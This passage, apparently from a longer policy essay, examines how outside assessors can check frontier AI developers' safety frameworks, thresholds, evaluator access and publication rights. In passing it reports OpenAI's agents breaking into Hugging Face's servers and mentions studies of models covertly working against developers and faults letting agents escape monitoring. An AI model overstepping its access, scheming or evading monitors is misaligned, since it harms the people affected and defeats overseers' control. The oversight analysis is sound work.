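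Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The youth of the field therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores, since some companies had already made promises that others had not.

Even that combination of best scores would have reached only 39 per cent in risk analysis, which includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. None stated both a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about the limit. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and most used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without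 specifying how much uplift is meaningful.

The companies promised little outside verification of their evaluations. None scored above 25 per cent on having third parties vet or contribute to its methods. Anthropic scored highest, at 50 per cent, on letting outsiders repeat its evaluations, but it would do so only at its discretion. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for roughly annual reviews, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review might establish that Anthropic had applied its thresholds, but not that it had set them at the right level.

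Because these scores rate documents, a company can earn credit for a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model, while one with careful habits but a short policy will score badly. The researchers acknowledge this, and also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

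### When a threshold changes

Developers should revise thresholds when they learn something new. But a developer may also want to revise a threshold because a model is about to cross it, and outsiders will often have trouble telling which reason is behind a revision.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives two examples of developers removing specifics from their frameworks. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 replaced that figure with a reference to "historical rates". xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

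Anthropic has documented its changes better, but they have also been controversial. Its first policy, in 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), stricter for more capable models. In that policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had still not defined ASL-4.

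Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had described these thresholds as still in progress, and Anthropic (2026) lists new thresholds for safeguards beyond ASL-3 as a March 2025 revision. Obsolete countered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", and that the new policy didn't include them.

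Anthropic had therefore done part of what it promised. It had described the dangerous abilities in general terms but had not specified the tests that would warn of them, which are the part an outsider could most easily check. The main list of revisions did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did. An assessor could have reported all this without judging whether the change was wise.

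Anthropic made a much larger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 2.2 allowed it to deploy a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold and had the required safeguards. Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's commitments to pause unilaterally and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

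In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

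Anthropic also doubted that a company could meet the strictest requirements on its own. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It adds in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

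The case against version 3.0 is that a promise to stop is most valuable when the company has the most to lose by stopping. Obsolete had already questioned in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. It cited an unnamed safety researcher at a leading AI company who expected voluntary rules to work only until AI approached human level and competitive pressure took over. Some researchers also worry about safeguards that depend on what competitors do, because one company's lower standard can give the next an excuse to lower its own. OpenAI has a clause of this kind, though it promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

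The timing of version 3.0 supports more than one interpretation. Two weeks before publishing it, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research, and that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic may simply have replaced a rule that no longer worked, and it explained its reasons at length. But the explanation does not show whether it would have made the same change if its models had been further from the threshold.

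Anthropic issued four more versions by July. In version 3.1 it clarified that doubling referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and in version 3.3 it revised the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers changes to both thresholds. With revisions this frequent, an assessor has to establish which version applied on the day of each decision.

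### What an assessor can attest, and who should decide the rest

If the developer includes its thresholds in the dated test plan it gives the assessor, the assessor can attest that the thresholds predate the results. The plan should also fix the confidence level and the burden of proof, since a developer that left either open could still choose its conclusion after seeing the results. The assessor can also compare successive versions of a framework, list every threshold that changed, and report how close the developer's models were to each one at the time.

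An assessor can easily check whether a developer followed its rule when the rule is specific. At OpenAI, an assessor could confirm that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed a model and find out whether leadership took its advice. Confirming that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk would be much harder, because no one has specified how much is sufficient.

Discretionary decisions are harder still to check. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it considers this appropriate. An assessor could confirm that the pause happened, but could not attest that it ended at the right time unless Anthropic wrote down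 in advance the conditions for ending it.

An assessor could also check whether the developer's three decisions are consistent. Suppose the developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, expects 500 novices to try, and sets a threshold that lets the model raise each novice's chance of success by 1 in 50,000. The total added risk is then about 1 in 100, ten times the risk the developer accepts. The assessor can report this contradiction without judging whether 1 in 1,000 is reasonable.

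Whether a threshold is reasonable is a value judgement, and there is a good case for leaving it to regulators or the public. The people an attack would harm have not agreed to the risk, and most have no share in the developer's profits. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. In the shorter run, it suggests that standards bodies or auditors might review such arguments voluntarily. Such reviews would check the reasoning but would not set a publicly agreed limit on risk.

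Regulators may not set risk thresholds well. Anthropic complains that governments have acted slowly on AI safety, and officials often know less about a model than the company that built it. Members of the public disagree about risk, and their views would probably depend on what they expected to gain from the technology. A public limit might therefore be crude and need frequent revision. But without one, each developer's own risk tolerance applies by default, and most developers haven't stated theirs clearly enough for anyone to object to it.

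Until a public body sets a risk limit, an assessor could ask the developer to state its own limit as a probability and a severity, and could publish that limit alongside the assessor's opinion. The developer might refuse, since few companies would want to publish what chance of catastrophe they consider acceptable. The assessor could then report the refusal.

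## Access, publication rights and independence

Most of the checks described so far depend on material that only the developer has. An assessor can compare a threshold with its earlier drafts only if the developer hands over the drafts, and can count abandoned tests only if somebody kept a record. The public learns the result only if the contract allows the assessor to publish it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated new terms with several assessors, partly in public, so outsiders can see in some detail what each side asked for and got.

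### What an assessor has to see

An assessor needs different material for each part of the evaluation process, and even a cooperative developer may be unable to supply all of it.

| What the assessor is checking | What it needs to see | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | The dated test plan, the log of every run, including unreported ones, and records of computing use | Tests that staff tried informally on a system without a log |
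| Testing effort | Complete transcripts with the model's own reasoning, plus the harness and token budgets | Transcripts that the developer left out when it chose a sample |
| The model tested | The released version, versions saved during training, any version that doesn't refuse requests, and models that only staff use | A stronger internal model that nobody mentioned |
| Thresholds | Dated drafts and the messages in which staff discussed them | Arguments from a meeting without minutes |
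| Release decision | The advice that leadership received, including objections | Objections that employees never wrote down |

Often only an employee could tell the assessor what is missing. Chiodo, the mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none, and that they primarily need access to people. Staff can point to the few documents that matter. They can also explain that a test that looks abandoned was simply broken, which can prevent an unfair accusation.

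Access to unreleased models has improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the evaluator use their most capable internal models and read those models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally.

### Showing that nothing is missing

An assessor can check that a published score is accurate by finding the record behind it. To check that the published results are complete, the assessor has to start from a record kept for another purpose and see whether each test in it appears in the report. Checking completeness is much harder when the developer controls all the records.

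If a developer ran 400 tests on a model and the 10 with the worst results were missing from the log, an assessor could compare all 390 remaining entries with the system card and find nothing wrong. To detect the gap, the assessor would need a second record, such as a list of every job run on the company's computers. If that list had 1,000 entries, including the 10 missing tests, a random sample of 100 would have a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 250 would have a 94 per cent chance. These figures assume that the assessor can recognise an unlabelled job as a test and that nobody has altered the second list too. Altering both records would probably require more people to cooperate, which offers some protection.

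Records can also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They might not have noticed that data was missing if whole conversations had been left out without leaving visible gaps.

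A summary can also hide a gap in the evidence. For one risk report, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about what its model could do, then followed up with five whose answers had been less reassuring than the rest. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that METR saw only summaries of those follow-up conversations. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

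An assessor could therefore defend a statement such as "we found no unreported tests in the following records", with a list of the records and who supplied them, but not the claim that there were no unreported tests. The difference matters most for the developers that readers have most reason to distrust, because they are the most likely to have removed something from the records.

### Anthropic's three tiers

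On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Reuters described the terms.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Does Anthropic have to approve publication? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the evaluator publicly dispute redactions? | Anthropic approves the whole report | Yes | Yes |
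| Evaluators named | SecureBio | None | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

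This access suits a review of the evaluation process well, because people who work alongside the risk team can see how it chooses tests and which results it argues about. The ban on sharing architecture details probably matters little for checking benchmarks or thresholds, but it may matter more for elicitation, where outsiders already know less than the developer.

The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also promised that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and limitations of its work, according to a fuller Reuters report. Anthropic's terms on redactions are close to what METR asked for. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks,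 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article. That is generous, but an employee with unwelcome information may also want an assurance that managers won't learn who shared it. A company that can't block a report might still delay it by arguing about redactions until the model concerned is out of date.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison counted against Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow a process developed over decades. Krell expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's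 documents. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas METR is inside Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of it. Depending on the task, assessors can see models saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to some of the staff responsible. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

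- Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It will set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is agreed in outline.
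- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to see what is missing or could be better, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's task comes closest to a review of the evaluation process. Goodfire's task is mostly to give the developer extra help, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work. OpenAI says this first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. As OpenAI describes them, none of the four tasks is to examine how the company chooses tests and thresholds for biological weapons.

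The limits are clearest in Apollo's agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

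Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and is reasonable for many subjects, but it is a serious obstacle to checking whether records are complete. If an employee tells Apollo that a colleague deleted a bad test result, the record that would confirm this no longer exists. Apollo would then have to find some other trace or ask OpenAI to confirm the deletion.

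In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees not on the approved list may approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

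OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims in question. She may well be right about those claims, but an assessor that can examine only agreed claims can't easily discover that the developer should have made a different one. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors, and thought it plausible that OpenAI had kept a separate commitment under the White House Accord, but he concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge.

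### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside assessors. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

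Wang gave a different account, saying that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed this access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed the real reason for his dismissal was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

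OpenAI denied all of this. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A longer statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* describes a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter covered, and repeats OpenAI's commitment to embedding assessors. OpenAI gave no details, because it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

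Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, but the effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and anyone at OpenAI who deals with an assessor now has a reason to check with a manager first. A company could reduce that fear by writing down what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives those on it some clarity, but the company can also use it to infer whom an assessor is likely to have spoken to.

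### From a veto to disputed redactions

Assessors' rights to publish have grown unevenly since METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a statement from that period in which METR said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments from developers. By October 2025, METR was reading both redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports. That month it found the redactions in one report justified on balance (METR, 2025), and in March 2026 it judged the redactions in another against four criteria (METR, 2026).

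These redactions were to Anthropic's own text, and Anthropic had more control over METR's. When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report that spring, its nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information, and Anthropic also had a "general ability to veto" the review. Anthropic used neither power. METR said the veto existed because the process was still a pilot, and that it aimed to limit such control to redactions in future. Even an unused veto can lead an assessor to soften its wording. This one was less dangerous because the terms let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so readers would probably have noticed if no review had appeared.

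METR's pilot with four companies, published that May, gave none of them the right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some interesting supporting details without saying where. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices, including which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment, which sounds reasonable, but readers can't check those judgments.

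METR and Redwood then accepted tighter terms to study OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who was escorted and used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

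In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed. Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

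By November, METR could publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo could explain how OpenAI's redactions affected its conclusions. This is much better for readers than a veto, because they know to be careful when an evaluator disagrees with a redaction, whereas a vetoed report gives them no warning.

### What developers want to protect

Developers have real secrets and, according to Reuters' sources, worry that evaluators working inside the company could take proprietary information to a rival. Both Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations. Evaluators can also be targets for thieves. METR's *Updates* (2026) include an August notice about two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. Some findings could help attackers directly, such as a description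 of an unfixed fault that lets an agent escape monitoring.

The companies have discussed two precautions that could considerably harm the assessment. One is to have employees watch embedded evaluators, which would make it difficult for evaluators to talk privately with staff. The other is to stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would be easier to justify, but in such a small field it would leave fewer specialists available and make it harder to compare companies.

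Commercial secrets and evidence of risk often overlap. For example, a new training method that lets a model work for much longer without losing track of its task is valuable to competitors, but it could also be why last year's token budget is now too small for a fair test. If the developer redacts the method, readers lose the evidence for the assessor's criticism of the budget.

Chiodo told Krywko that an access proposal that begins by reserving the right to redact has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question". Amodei had stated that Anthropic could not redact a finding for being unfavourable, but Edwards remained wary. Her concern seems justified where the developer alone decides what counts as sensitive. Chiodo's position goes too far, because few companies would open their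 systems to someone who could publish everything, and some details should stay secret. A better arrangement might let a neutral third party read the disputed passage and decide within a fixed number of days whether it can be redacted.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who assesses them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that control over access gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. METR and Redwood came close to confirming such leverage in the Hugging Face case. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

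Financial ties to developers are a more familiar problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many assessors are small enough for one company's contracts to matter a great deal to them. Staff who came from a developer may still own shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job there later. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and receive no funding from it. METR is less exposed than most to the loss of a single contract. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though developers had previously given it free computing credits for its research.

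Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives. It may be, but readers of any Goodfire assessment of OpenAI's models would still want to know that OpenAI had recently tried to buy the company.

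Daily contact can weaken an assessor's judgement even when no money is involved. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But assessors kept at a distance would miss things that nobody wrote down, which they learn through daily contact. Rotating assessors every year or so might preserve most of that benefit. That requires enough qualified people, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, which six people can't do.

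The usual evidence on conflicts of interest comes from financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie write that empirical work has shown that auditors' incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour, but they don't quantify the bias. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A single scandal is poor evidence of how often this happens. The bias could be smaller among AI assessors than accounting firms because many are nonprofits with a mission to reduce risk, or larger because they have no legal right to the access they depend on.

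### Minimum conditions and proposals for reform

A group of evaluation organisations set out what it considers the least that developers should accept in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. It has five conditions:

- The assessor is independent. It has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest. The developer doesn't own or govern it, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
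- The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they are free to report where they disagree. OpenAI's four agreements fit this condition better than Anthropic's highest tier, which has only METR in it.
- Assessors can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety.
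- The developer doesn't retaliate against assessors for unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
- Assessors get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including one-to-one conversations with staff. METR's position at Anthropic is close to this, and Apollo's at OpenAI is not.

The conditions are sensible, although several signatories lead organisations that would gain work from such arrangements. The exception for intellectual property is the weakest part, because developers could use it to justify most of the redactions they already want. The ban on retaliation protects assessors but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them, and the OpenAI dispute suggests those employees need protection too.

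The scope of the assessment matters as much as the assessor's freedom. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The audits were apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

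Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that developers should not choose their own assessors. Leading AI companies would pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Top companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set minimum qualifications. Assessors who work with only one company would rotate after a set period, as listed companies' auditors must in the United Kingdom, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

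The fund would remove the most obvious conflict of interest at little cost to the companies. However, Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to convene the founding members, which could give the companies influence over the fund's rules. A developer could also accept the fund's chosen assessor but give it very little access, unless contributors had a binding duty to open their records.

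Somebody would also have to check the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose formal accreditation once standards exist, and interface's *Position Statement* recommends that the European Union's AI Office oversee a network of accredited evaluators and hold them to high standards of competence, independence and integrity. An accrediting body could go further and re-examine a sample of finished assessments each year, including redacted passages and the assessors' notes on what they requested but did not receive. It could then compare how hard different assessors pushed for missing records, which readers can't do from a single published report.

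## Existing standards and laws, and what they leave undecided

An accrediting body would need rules for assessors, and assessors need criteria for judging developers. Governments and standards bodies have published several documents that might supply them. A document's usefulness in the hypothetical biological weapons case depends on whether it requires anything specific about the choice of benchmarks, elicitation or thresholds. If it does, an assessor can compare the developer's conduct with the requirement and report the result.

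Some of these documents are voluntary guidance for people who run tests. They include AI 800-2, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, and *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. ISO/IEC 42001 is a formal standard for how an organisation manages AI. Developers can use the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Illinois, California and New York have passed laws, and six companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

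| Document | Benchmark choice | Elicitation | Thresholds | Could an assessor report against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary, draft) | Choose benchmarks that fit a stated objective | Optimise performance where the objective calls for it | None | Yes, on method and records |
| International network's guidance (voluntary) | Record what each benchmark measures and check its quality | Tune on separate questions and record every setting tried | None | Yes on records, no on whether the effort was enough |
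| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, leads to a certificate) | The company defines its own testing methods | Nothing specific | The company sets its own risk criteria | Yes, on whether the company follows its management system |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, supports a binding law) | Valid, reproducible, state-of-the-art tests | State of the art, matched to realistic misusers | The developer defines measurable tiers | Partly |
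| Illinois SB 315 (binding, audits from 2028) | Not specified | Not specified | The developer describes its own | Yes, on the law's duties and the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 (voluntary for developers) | The auditor proposes its own | The auditor proposes its own | Not specified | Not until the state and the auditors have written their criteria |
| California AB 1405 (binding on auditors from 2029) | None | None | None | No, because it regulates the auditors |
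| New York RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | Not specified | Not specified | The developer describes its own | Yes, on published commitments, but no audit is compulsory |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None reported | None reported | None reported | Only on whether the promised controls exist |

As far as is publicly known, none of the nine sets a capability threshold for a dangerous ability.

### Guidance on running tests

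NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks for language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency took comments on the initial draft until 31 March 2026 and hopes people will adopt the practices voluntarily. The international network still cited the draft in July, and NIST had apparently not published a final version by late November. An assessor can use the draft, but the assessor's report should identify the version because the wording may change.

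The international network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests, but most of it applies equally well to developers. Under this guidance, an evaluator first writes down why it is testing, for instance to compare models or to assess a risk of misuse. It then defines the exact ability it wants to measure and acknowledges what that definition leaves out. In the biological weapons case, "working out from a written description why a common laboratory procedure failed" would be a better definition than "skill in biology", which is too vague. It would also make clear that the test doesn't measure manual skill.

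Next, the evaluator surveys the available benchmarks, notes what it expects each one to measure, and reads some of the questions where possible. If a benchmark is only related to the ability and doesn't measure it directly, the evaluator needs evidence for the connection, such as experts' judgement or a description of how an attacker would proceed. The evaluator also checks whether the questions are varied and numerous enough, whether they are too easy or too hard, and whether the model may have seen them in training. Evaluators of frontier models should pay special attention to saturation.

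The guidance also warns of an easily missed bias. Once evaluators decide to use software for marking, they tend to choose abilities that software can mark. The network therefore wants them to justify using automatic marking and to check the software's marks against human marks on a sample of answers.

An assessor could ask the developer for all these records and report which ones exist, but judging their quality would be harder. For example, the guidance calls for a "clear rationale" for the choice of tasks, and a developer can give one for a poor test.

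The most concrete advice on elicitation is to divide the questions into three sets. The evaluator experiments by hand on two to five questions, refines its prompts and settings on a further 70 to 80 per cent, and uses the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. According to the network, reusing tuning questions for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An assessor could check for this quite easily by comparing question numbers in the logs.

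Separating the questions makes the score less precise. A 50-question test would leave only 10 to 15 questions for the final score. If the model got 4 of 10 right, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 17 to 69 per cent, compared with 28 to 54 per cent for 20 right out of 50. A developer that followed this advice on a small benchmark could rarely rule out a threshold near the middle of the scale. The network calls the split percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total. Elicitation with separate questions therefore needs large benchmarks, which are expensive to write for dangerous subjects.

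Under the guidance, evaluators should also record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why. The record should cover how long the model could reason, how many attempts it had, which company's computers ran it, and whether its safeguards were on. The guidance also endorses preregistration, which in this field means approving the experiments and a draft of the report before the model arrives. An assessor with these records could see and report much of what a system card leaves out, for example that the developer tried 14 configurations and published the score from the third best.

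The network does not specify how much effort an evaluator must put into elicitation, which it defines as drawing out ability "to a relevant level". That wording is about as flexible as the "strongest credible" setup in OpenAI's playbook. The network also does not say whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, although most outside evaluators have small budgets.

The advice to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences is a sensible way for evaluators to catch a badly configured model. But an assessor whose job is to check those same scores may stop looking for problems once its own results match them.

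The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people, which are the tests that matter most for many safety decisions. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. It would therefore help an assessor review a quiz about pathogens, but not a laboratory study with novices or a decision about what the quiz score means.

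Some of this may come from NIST. On 24 November 2026 the agency asked for comments on another draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. Agreed methods for measuring uplift would be valuable because many developers define their thresholds in terms of it, but someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

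NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also sponsors new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with the data company Scale AI. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models answered most questions even when they recognised that the chemistry could serve a harmful purpose.

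Because Scale keeps the questions private, models are less likely to have trained on them, and an assessor with access could use DualChem to check a developer's own chemistry results. But nobody has agreed on the score at which a model becomes dangerous, so a score of 67 per cent could worry one assessor and reassure another. Scale is also not fully independent of developers, since Meta, which develops frontier models, bought almost half of it in 2025.

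### What an ISO certificate covers

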